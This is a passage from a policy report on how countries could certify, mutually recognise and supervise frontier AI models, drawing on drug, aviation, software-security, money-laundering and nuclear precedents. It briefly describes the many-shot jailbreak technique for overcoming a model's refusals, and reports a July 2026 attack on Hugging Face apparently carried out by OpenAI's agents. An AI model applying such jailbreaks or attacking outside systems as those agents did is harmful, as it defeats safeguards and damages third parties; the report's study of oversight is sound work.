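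Britain also has an International Recognition Procedure, in place since January 2024, for drugs that a trusted regulator has already approved. Companies must supply that regulator's original assessment. The trusted regulators are those of Australia, Canada, the EU and its member states, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. Britain aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in harder ones, and it can still refuse approval. Despite its name, the procedure is closer to reliance than to mutual recognition.

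The British route requires less work than Project Orbis but starts later, because another regulator has to approve the drug first. The delay matters little for a medicine that doctors will use for 20 years, but an AI model may be out of date within months, so Project Orbis is the better precedent for AI.

### Software security: how far recognition can go

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory, often a private one, examines the product, and a national body issues the certificate. About 30 countries have signed an arrangement to recognise these certificates, though only some of them issue any. The issuing bodies periodically inspect one another's work.

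The standard has seven assurance levels. The lowest requires testers to check that the product works as its documents describe, and the highest requires the developer to prove mathematically that parts of the design are secure. A higher level means that testers have examined the product more rigorously, not that it has more security features.

Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, but they still accept evaluations up to level 4 if the laboratory follows detailed requirements that the members have agreed for that type of product. A group of European countries recognises higher levels for a few types of product, such as smart cards, where their laboratories have long experience.

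The limit exists because a search for subtle weaknesses depends on the skill of the people doing it, whereas two competent laboratories following the same checklist can reach much the same result. Governments are also reluctant to rely on foreign certificates for products that protect secrets, and the arrangement lets them refuse a certificate on those grounds.

The same problem is more severe for frontier models. Britain could probably accept an American finding that Alder's servers meet a published security standard. It would have much more difficulty accepting a finding that Alder's model cannot help build a weapon, because the reliability of that finding depends on how hard the testers tried. Countries could therefore recognise each other's routine checks first and keep the difficult evaluations under reliance or validation until they have compared their testing methods.

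### What AI institutes already do together

Governments have begun comparing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026). China is not a member. The members agreed on the new name in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

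The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024. In the second, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders of that exercise. Multilingual testing suits joint work because few institutes have testers who speak all the languages.

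In the third exercise, published in July 2025, members tested whether AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The British institute's account does not list the United States among the participants. That absence is serious because the network is meant to compare ways of testing frontier models, and most developers of those models are American.

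Small differences in method can change a result enormously. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. One institute gives it a single attempt per task and reports a success rate of 20%. Another gives it ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the second institute will report:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Both figures are correct, but a regulator with a 50% limit would approve the model based on one and refuse it based on the other. Countries cannot rely on each other's scores until they agree on such details.

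The network has published a document on best practice, but its work is limited to shared methods and joint testing. It does not issue certificates or judge whether a model is fit for release. Britain and the United States went slightly further in late 2024, when their institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results, though neither institute could block a model.

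### Secrets, clearances and conflicting aims

If British officials cannot see the questions in the US government's classified benchmark, they cannot repeat the test and will learn little from a good score. To avoid spreading secret questions, each country could write its own and exchange only the results. The institutes could also test one another. A developer could train several harmless-looking models to have a hidden ability, and each institute would try to find it. This would show whose results deserve trust, without revealing anyone's questions.

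Staff need security clearances to see classified evidence, and one government's clearance is not automatically accepted by another. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence with the United States for decades, so they could probably arrange access for a few testers. Kenya and Singapore would find it harder. Most likely, a small group of countries would see the full evidence and a larger group would have to accept their conclusions.

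Export controls can interrupt a review. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to an article on Mondaq. The restriction applied to every foreign national, which would include a British government tester. The article adds that the department increasingly imposes such controls through letters to individual companies. Other governments have not seen these letters, so they cannot plan for the rules in them. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes how the episode strengthened foreign governments' desire to depend less on American technology.

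Governments also want different things from a review. The American framework concentrates on hacking, the EU's rules cover a wider set of systemic risks, and China mainly tests the content of a model's output. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that both the British and American institutes have moved towards national security, which should make it easier for the two countries to agree on what to test. But close cooperation on security may give each a reason to hide its findings, especially if a model discovers a flaw in government systems.

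An agreement could therefore cover one danger at a time. Britain might accept American evidence on hacking but run its own tests for biological weapons risks. It would also have to consider that the American testing centre, CAISI, could change a great deal within a year. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it, and the successor resigned a few months later, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

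### Whether the US framework restricts sharing with foreign governments

Nobody outside the administration and the companies can be certain whether the framework lets a developer show a closed model to British testers before release, because the text is secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them, but that does not settle the question for closed models. In October Conner listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's open questions.

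It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be one of the trusted partners that get a model after the US government has had it for up to 30 days. If it can, a British review could start a month after the American one and still finish before public release.

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

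According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the British institute early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that his government had worked with Washington to keep this access. Asked how long it would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models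 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The framework probably does not ban sharing outright, since the White House could stop and resume it within weeks without announcing any change to the framework. But the administration evidently believes that it can decide whether a foreign government sees an American model. It is reasonable for the administration to want access first if the model might expose weaknesses in American systems. Britain's access, however, depends on goodwill, and the reports of the reversal mention no comparable assurance for Canada, Japan or the EU. A written agreement would help if it named the models it covered, set a deadline for access and required notice before any suspension.

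### How many days each arrangement takes

Suppose the United States, Britain and the EU each required a 30-day review. If Alder had to finish one before starting the next, the last decision would come after 90 days. If all three reviews ran at once, they would finish in 30 days, but Alder would go through three full evaluations. If one authority led with a full review and the other two then spent the same ten days checking selected points, the process would take 40 days.

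With *n* countries, a full review of *R* days and a check of *C* days:

- reviews in sequence take *n* × *R* days;
- full reviews in parallel take *R* days;
- a lead review followed by simultaneous checks takes *R* + *C* days.

The last column of the table adds up the days that each country's team spends on the model.

| Arrangement for three countries | Days until the last decision | Total team-days |
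|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 90 | 90 |
| In parallel | 30 | 90 |
| One lead, then two checks | 40 | 50 |

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into an index of AI capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model stayed at the top of that index for a median of 49 days. Under the sequential arrangement, customers in the first country could get Alder's model on day 30 and those in the third on day 90, 60 days later. By then, a typical leading model would have lost the top position. With a lead review, the other countries would be only ten days behind.

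The comparison is less useful for judging Alder's profits. Alder's time in the lead would start when its model went on sale, and if competitors had to wait equally long for their reviews, the delay would not change who was ahead. The delay would be expensive for Alder if competitors avoided the reviews, or if customers in one country could buy a newer model while those in another waited for an older one.

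A parallel review is fastest, but it needs three teams that can each do a full evaluation of a frontier model, and few governments have such a team. With ten countries, full reviews would take 300 team-days, while a lead review and nine checks would take 120. That saving seems to justify the ten extra days.

Repairs could delay the decision. Fable took 19 days to return with a better filter. If British testers found a similar fault on day 40, the repair and another ten-day check would push the decision to day 69. EASA and the FAA avoid some of this delay by reviewing a new aircraft at the same time. If British testers joined the American review early and found the fault on day 20, the same repair and check would end on day 49.

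Speed also has to be weighed against how many dangers the reviewers find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a full review catches half of all dangerous models and that a ten-day check catches a fifth of those the lead missed. If the reviews are independent and any country can refuse:

- the lead review alone catches 50%;
- the lead review and two checks catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%;
- three full reviews catch 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

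These gains shrink if every country runs the same tests, because every country will then miss the same dangers. EASA was the second authority to look at the 737 MAX, and its first validation did not stop the aircraft. A ten-day British check would therefore be more useful if the testers brought their own secret questions and looked at the model's original test records, including the parts the American authority had classified as low-risk.

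## Setting up an international certifying body

If ten countries each wanted to know whether the other nine supervised their AI developers properly, they would have to make 90 assessments in total. An international body could assess each country once and share the results, reducing the total to ten. No such body exists for AI, but researchers proposed one in 2023, and governments have used similar arrangements for airline regulation and anti-money-laundering controls for decades.

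### The range of jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight jobs that governments might do together and groups them into four possible institutions. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

| Possible institution | Main job | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
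| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps check that they do | Aviation, money-laundering and nuclear bodies | Persuading countries to join, and keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
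| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers and computing power | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

Only the second institution could certify anything, but the others could help it. For example, a country might accept stricter rules in return for access to the Collaborative's models.

Checks on compliance can be more or less intrusive. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or let an outside body examine their regulators. The most intrusive option is to let foreign inspectors into data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as the checks become more intrusive. Under the most detailed proposal, an outside body would examine each country's regulators.

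### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". National authorities would still regulate developers, and the IAIO would judge whether those authorities were doing their job.

Suppose an invented country, Norland, is home to a frontier developer. The cycle could work as follows, with the audit visits and the warning period borrowed from aviation and money-laundering practice:

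1. *Standards.* Member states agree on the minimum that a national system must do. They might require a regulator that can test a model before release and stop a dangerous one.
2. *Audit.* IAIO staff read Norland's laws, then visit the regulator to see whether it applies them.
3. *Certification.* If Norland passes, its developers can sell to every member country.
4. *Loss of certification.* If Norland's regulator stops enforcing the rules, the IAIO gives it a deadline to improve and then withdraws the certificate.
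5. *Enforcement.* Member countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from Norland. They can also stop selling it specialised chips.

The bans would be part of each member's own law, so the IAIO itself would not punish anyone. Trade sanctions usually suffer from a collective action problem, because every country wants Norland punished but would rather let others give up the trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with Norland would then risk losing its own certificate, so countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

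The proposal would let countries with frontier developers protect industrial secrets, since their own regulators would handle them. Countries without expert regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on their behalf. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start the regime and use their trade policies to attract others.

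Whether Norland joins depends on how much of its trade is at stake. If members would stop buying from it completely, joining pays once their share of the affected trade exceeds:

Break-even share = cost of complying ÷ value of the affected trade

If complying costs Norland $2bn a year and the affected trade is worth $10bn a year to it, Norland breaks even when member countries account for 20% of that trade. The United States and the EU together would easily exceed that share for most countries, but a group of small countries might not. A country with a huge home market has less to lose, and one that distrusts foreign auditors will see their visits as a major drawback of complying.

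The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell which chatbot its engineers used. If Norland's developer published its model's weights, manufacturers in certified countries could build the model into thousands of products. A ban on selling access to uncertified models would be much easier to enforce, though it would put less pressure on Norland.

The plan also leaves out AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect arms control to be slower and think the serious risks will appear first in civilian AI. Starting with civilian AI is reasonable, but a government could escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

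### Aviation audits and the American penalty

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards. Since 1999 it has audited how well its members supervise their airlines. Its auditors check, among other things, whether a country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a way of fixing safety problems. ICAO publishes the results and flags the worst failings as "significant safety concerns".

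ICAO only publishes findings, and each government decides how to respond, though Ho and colleagues write that countries ban flights from places without "ICAO-certification". The FAA has run its own ratings of countries since 1992. When a country fails, the FAA stops its airlines from adding flights to the United States and bars American airlines from using their own flight numbers to sell seats on the flights those airlines already operate.

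Thailand shows how effective this can be. In 2015 ICAO warned that Thai officials had not properly checked the airlines they licensed. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand, which depends heavily on tourism, set up a new aviation authority and re-examined the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

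Governments had good reason to comply because the penalty fell on airlines with the influence to press them to fix the problem. Governments could also do so themselves, by hiring inspectors and passing laws. And the United States was willing to penalise friendly countries, including Israel in 2008 and Mexico in 2021.

The aviation system works poorly on countries that have little access left to lose. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put foreign-owned aircraft on its own register without the consent of the countries where they were already registered. ICAO published a safety concern and the FAA downgraded Russia, but Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines. The airlines kept flying within Russia and to countries such as Turkey.

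A regulator can also pass an audit and later make a bad decision. The United States had scored well in its ICAO audit, but the FAA still certified the 737 MAX. A certificate for a country's AI oversight would similarly give no assurance about any particular model.

### The money-laundering lists

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Experts from other countries evaluate each country's laws and how well those laws work. A country with serious failings usually gets a year to improve. After that it may go on the "grey list", which comes with an action plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", which includes Iran and North Korea.

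Banks impose much of the penalty for being grey-listed, because they treat payments to and from a listed country as riskier. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, 2021) estimates that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The true effect may be smaller, since listed countries often have other economic problems. Still, governments work hard to get off the list. Pakistan, which was on it from 2018 to 2022, completed 34 actions to leave.

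But the lists have been better at changing laws than at stopping crime. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to apply them effectively. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered criminal money. A country could similarly satisfy an AI certifier by copying another country's law and appointing a regulator that has no staff able to test a model. To catch this, IAIO auditors would need to watch the regulator carry out a real test.

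Powerful countries are also less likely to be listed. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list. This weakness would matter more for AI because most frontier developers are American. If the IAIO could not withdraw the American certificate, it would have little power over the companies it most needed to influence. Other countries did reject an American product together when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but they did so after two crashes and could still buy from Airbus.

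Both systems are also slow. Thailand and Pakistan took years to recover their standing, while a leading AI model typically stays in first place for only weeks. A system that certifies countries can gradually improve their regulators, but an emergency needs a separate procedure.

### Inspecting directly, as with nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors weigh material, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. Much of this supports a simple sum:

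Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is roughly the amount the IAEA assumes a country would need for a first bomb.

Counting does not reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. It works better for chips, which are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of specialised AI chips, each with a unique identity number. But the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were computing.

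| What the IAEA has | What an AI inspectorate would need |
|---|---|
| Material that inspectors can weigh | A reliable register of advanced chips |
| A fixed quantity that signals danger | A compute threshold that someone keeps up to date |
| Swabs and cameras that reveal hidden work | A way to find undeclared data centres and check what the chips ran |
| Established rules for protecting secrets | Checks that do not expose weights or training methods |
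| A treaty that obliges most countries to admit inspectors | A similar duty that includes the United States and China |
| A route to the UN Security Council | A penalty that neither country could veto |

The second row may be the hardest to satisfy for long. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a data centre that large. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. If the number of chips fell tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for computing costs, a developer would need 3,200 after two years and 320 after four.

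Even with its advantages, the IAEA missed the secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before the 1991 Gulf War, while inspectors were checking the material Iraq had declared. In North Korea the inspectors did find discrepancies, but the country later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report violations, but other governments have to act on them.

Relying on national regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose, is more realistic for now than direct international inspection, since nobody has a proven way to inspect a training run without exposing it. If governments came to distrust each other's regulators, which is most likely between the United States and China, it would be worth adding direct inspection for the largest data centres.

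### The new organisation in Shanghai

China has created an international AI organisation that apparently does not certify anything. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Besides China, the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Arab 48 also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. Neither account names the United States or any EU country as a founder.

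The founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe, and equitable". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technologies and services as an aim. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported that when China proposed the body in 2025, a foreign ministry official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government.

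None of these accounts mentions a power to audit, certify or penalise countries. On this evidence, WAICO combines parts of Ho and colleagues' governance organisation and their Collaborative, without the compliance checks. It could add a certifying function later, but the US government would give little weight to a certificate from a Chinese-led body, and many WAICO members would probably distrust an American one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the launch conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The board in the IAIO plan is meant to provide this by including countries with and without frontier developers.

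### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After they met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), make nearly the same commitments, but the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls them an AI dialogue.

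The part closest to certification came on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually lead to shared test methods, the weakest of the five ways to use another country's work, but it would not oblige either country to test a model or accept the other's results.

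Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither statement creates a body to check compliance. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

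Even the incident channel needs institutions that the two countries may not have. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

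Access to chips could be a strong incentive for China to accept outside checks. Under the IAIO plan, a country could regain access by improving its oversight. But American chip controls are meant to preserve a lead over China, so better Chinese oversight would probably not end them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

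A smaller group could still begin without either country. The EU has binding rules for frontier models and a market that developers want to sell in, and Britain and Japan have institutes that test models. The three could write standards for national oversight and audit one another, which would show whether auditors can tell a competent AI regulator from a weak one. Enforcing the standards against outsiders would be much harder. The United States would probably fail an audit because it has no federal law on frontier models. The group would then have to either ignore the result or cut its own companies off from most of the best models.

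## Supervising a model after it has been certified

A certificate describes a model as it was when testers examined it. It can go out of date when the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or connects it to other systems, or when users and attackers find new ways of using it. A regulator therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new review, and the power to act if the model proves more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

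### A rule for material change

Developers adjust their models so often that a regulator could not review every change in full. It also could not simply exempt small changes, because a little extra training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

The EU's scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, which is based on Common Criteria, classifies changes to a certified product as minor or major. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) treats a change as major if it "may adversely impact the assurance" that the certificate gives. The manufacturer analyses the impact of each change, but the certification body decides how to classify it.

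A similar rule for AI would treat a change as material if it could make any finding in the certificate false. The developer would list the findings at risk, and the regulator would classify the change. This is another reason for certificates to state specific findings instead of calling a model "safe".

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has a certificate for its flagship model running on its own servers. Testers let the model search the web but not run programs, and gave it prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

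| Change | Findings it could make false | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| An extra safety filter | Usually none | No, unless it replaces or weakens an existing safeguard |
| Further training | Potentially all of them | Yes, unless it follows a plan approved in advance |
| Permission to run programs | What the model can do by itself | Yes |
| A context window of one million tokens | How well the model's refusals hold up in long prompts | Yes, but only some tests need repeating |

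The filter is the easiest case, but even a repair can create a new weakness, which is roughly why the EU scheme counts a change that fixes an exploitable flaw as major. The best solution is to let Alder install an urgent filter immediately and have it tested afterwards.

Further training changes a model's weights, so the old test results may no longer apply. New tools don't change the weights, but some, unlike a calculator, give the model new ways to act on the outside world. For example, a model that could only describe how to break into a server can now try to do it.

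The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Enlarging it can make a model easier to misuse. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that attackers could overcome a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answered dangerous questions, and that the attack worked better with more exchanges. A larger window also lets a model search a bigger program for security flaws. Alder should therefore repeat its jailbreak and hacking tests at the new length, but it would not need a new security inspection.

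Small changes can add up. Suppose Alder's certified version succeeds at a hacking task 12% of the time, and each update adds two percentage points. If the rule requires a review only when an update adds more than three points to the previous version's score, five updates will bring the score to 22% without triggering a review. If Alder instead has to compare each update with the certified version, the second update will trigger one. The European scheme likewise allows a series of minor changes to count as a major one.

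### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has found a way to avoid reviewing every significant change to medical software separately. A company that sells software for detecting strokes in brain scans may want to retrain it every year. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The process works like this:

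1. The company describes each change it plans, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It explains how it will develop and test the change, and sets the pass marks. The test data must be new to the software and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
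4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again, as long as they pass the agreed tests.

The FDA also recommends telling users that updates may change how the software performs. If a company releases a significant change that its plan doesn't cover, it will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the agency can have it seized or seek a court order. The guidance includes a flowchart to help companies decide when they must apply again, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

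Alder could use such a plan for monthly training that teaches its model to refuse newly discovered kinds of dangerous request. The regulator would set the pass marks and add secret tests to check that the training had not made the model more capable of causing harm. The plan would work much less well for training meant to improve the model's general capabilities. Stroke software has one job, and doctors can measure how well it does that job, but Alder can't list every ability its model might gain.

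### Repair orders that follow an aircraft

A change plan covers changes a company expects. Aviation authorities deal with unexpected defects through airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or modify aircraft of a particular type.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. EASA (2026) linked the event to a weakness that a software update had introduced in one of the aircraft's computers. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data the computer needed. An update might likewise make a certified AI model less safe.

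The response had several steps:

1. EASA, which acts for the countries where Airbus designs its aircraft, issued an emergency directive on 28 November. Airlines had to replace the affected computers or correct their software before the next flight after 29 November, a deadline that EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) later repeated.
2. The directive went to authorities in the countries where the aircraft were registered, because international rules make those countries responsible for keeping them airworthy. Under the rules quoted in Transport Malta's *Airworthiness Directives* (2023), a country can adopt such an order directly.
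3. The directive applied immediately in all EASA member states. The FAA had to issue its own, because American rules bind owners of US-registered aircraft only to FAA directives, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains. It did so by the next day.
4. Airlines made the repairs. In general, they can also ask the authority to approve another method that is equally safe.

The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware, but on newer ones the repair essentially reversed the recent update and took a few hours at most. The FAA counted about 545 affected aircraft on the US register. AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025) reports that the FAA let airlines fly them to a workshop without passengers.

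An AI regulator could require developers to keep the last certified version of a model ready to use. If an update proved dangerous, the developer could then switch customers back to the earlier version within hours instead of leaving them without a model. This would not help if the earlier version had the same flaw.

Airworthiness directives reach the whole fleet because every aircraft is registered and its operator may not fly it without complying. A model on its developer's servers is even easier to correct, since the developer can fix it for every customer. Models whose weights have been downloaded are harder to correct because nobody keeps a register of the copies.

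### Patches for certified software

Software companies sometimes have to repair a flaw before an evaluator has time to examine the repair. The European scheme's rules, which the European Commission adopted in January 2024, let a manufacturer include a patching procedure in its original certification. The testing laboratory checks that the procedure works and that patches to other parts of the product can't weaken the certified part. The manufacturer can then use one of three routes, each with a deadline of five working days:

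- If the patch affects only uncertified parts, the manufacturer reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If the patch makes a minor change agreed in advance, the manufacturer sends it to the laboratory for review, and the certification body updates the certificate.
- If the patch repairs a confirmed critical flaw, the manufacturer sends it for re-evaluation but may install it while the laboratory works.

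A major change that repairs a less serious flaw has to go through the ordinary review.

The third route would suit an AI developer that has just learned of a serious jailbreak. Alder could install a new filter the same day and send it to the testers within five working days. *Certified Safe* suggests a similar process for training that corrects a safety problem, in which the developer would notify the regulator and keep the model in service while testers repeated a sample of the original tests. A developer might try to pass off an ordinary upgrade as an urgent repair, so the third route should cover only changes that restrict what users can do, and the regulator should be able to reverse them.

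### Access, inspections and sanctions

A supervisor cannot rely on developers to report every problem. *Certified Safe* proposes repeating capability tests after release with the best techniques available at the time, but argues that certificates need no regular renewal. The European scheme normally limits a certificate to five years and allows a new assessment of an unchanged product when threats change. Five years would be far too long for a frontier model. A short retest every three months, and after any major advance in the tools people use with models, would be more useful than a fixed expiry date.

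Testers would need continued access to the model with and without its filters, and to the certified version for comparison. European certificate holders must keep a sample of the certified product for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. Alder could similarly keep a secure copy of the weights.

National authorities in the European scheme must check at least 4% of certificates each year, chosen according to risk. If there were 30 certified frontier models, that minimum would be only one or two a year, but a supervisor could inspect all 30. Inspectors could check that the developer's servers run the certified weights, that its security meets the agreed standard and that staff investigate warnings. *Certified Safe* also proposes collecting reports of near misses, such as a jailbreak that a researcher finds before a criminal does.

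Sanctions should be more severe when the danger is greater or the developer refuses to cooperate. The regulator could begin by adding a condition, such as identity checks for customers who use hacking tools. It could then impose a fine, switch off a dangerous feature, suspend the model or withdraw its certificate. In an emergency it should be able to go straight to suspension.

The European scheme gives a company up to 30 days to propose a remedy when a product no longer meets the requirements. The certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. If an exploitable flaw can't be repaired, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. After withdrawal, the scheme itself only stops the company from promoting the product as certified. An AI law would have to state that losing the certificate also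 ends the right to offer the model.

Fines alone may be too weak. New York caps fines at the same low levels as Illinois, according to The Paypers, so a large developer would probably worry more about a suspension.

### How fast developers must report incidents

The reporting deadlines in New York, California and the EU's voluntary code of practice differ considerably. The last column applies them to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, assuming that all three covered it and that the deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. In fact, New York's law was not yet in force, and the attack may not meet every definition of a reportable incident.

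| Rules | Deadline after the developer learns of the incident | Hugging Face example |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | 25 July |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |

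The attack had ended on 13 July, so the week OpenAI took to identify its own agents would have caused more delay than the difference between the New York and EU deadlines. A supervisor should therefore also check how well developers monitor their models, since they can only report incidents they detect.

A developer may not understand an incident after 72 hours, and a rushed report can be wrong. The EU code therefore asks for a first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. New York's 72-hour deadline would work well with similar follow-up reports. California's 15-day deadline is too long for a cyberattack that could spread to other companies, although its 24-hour rule helps when lives are in immediate danger.

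Officials must also be able to use what they receive. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort it. If officials receive many reports of minor errors, they could easily miss one that needs an answer the same day.

### When one country suspends a model

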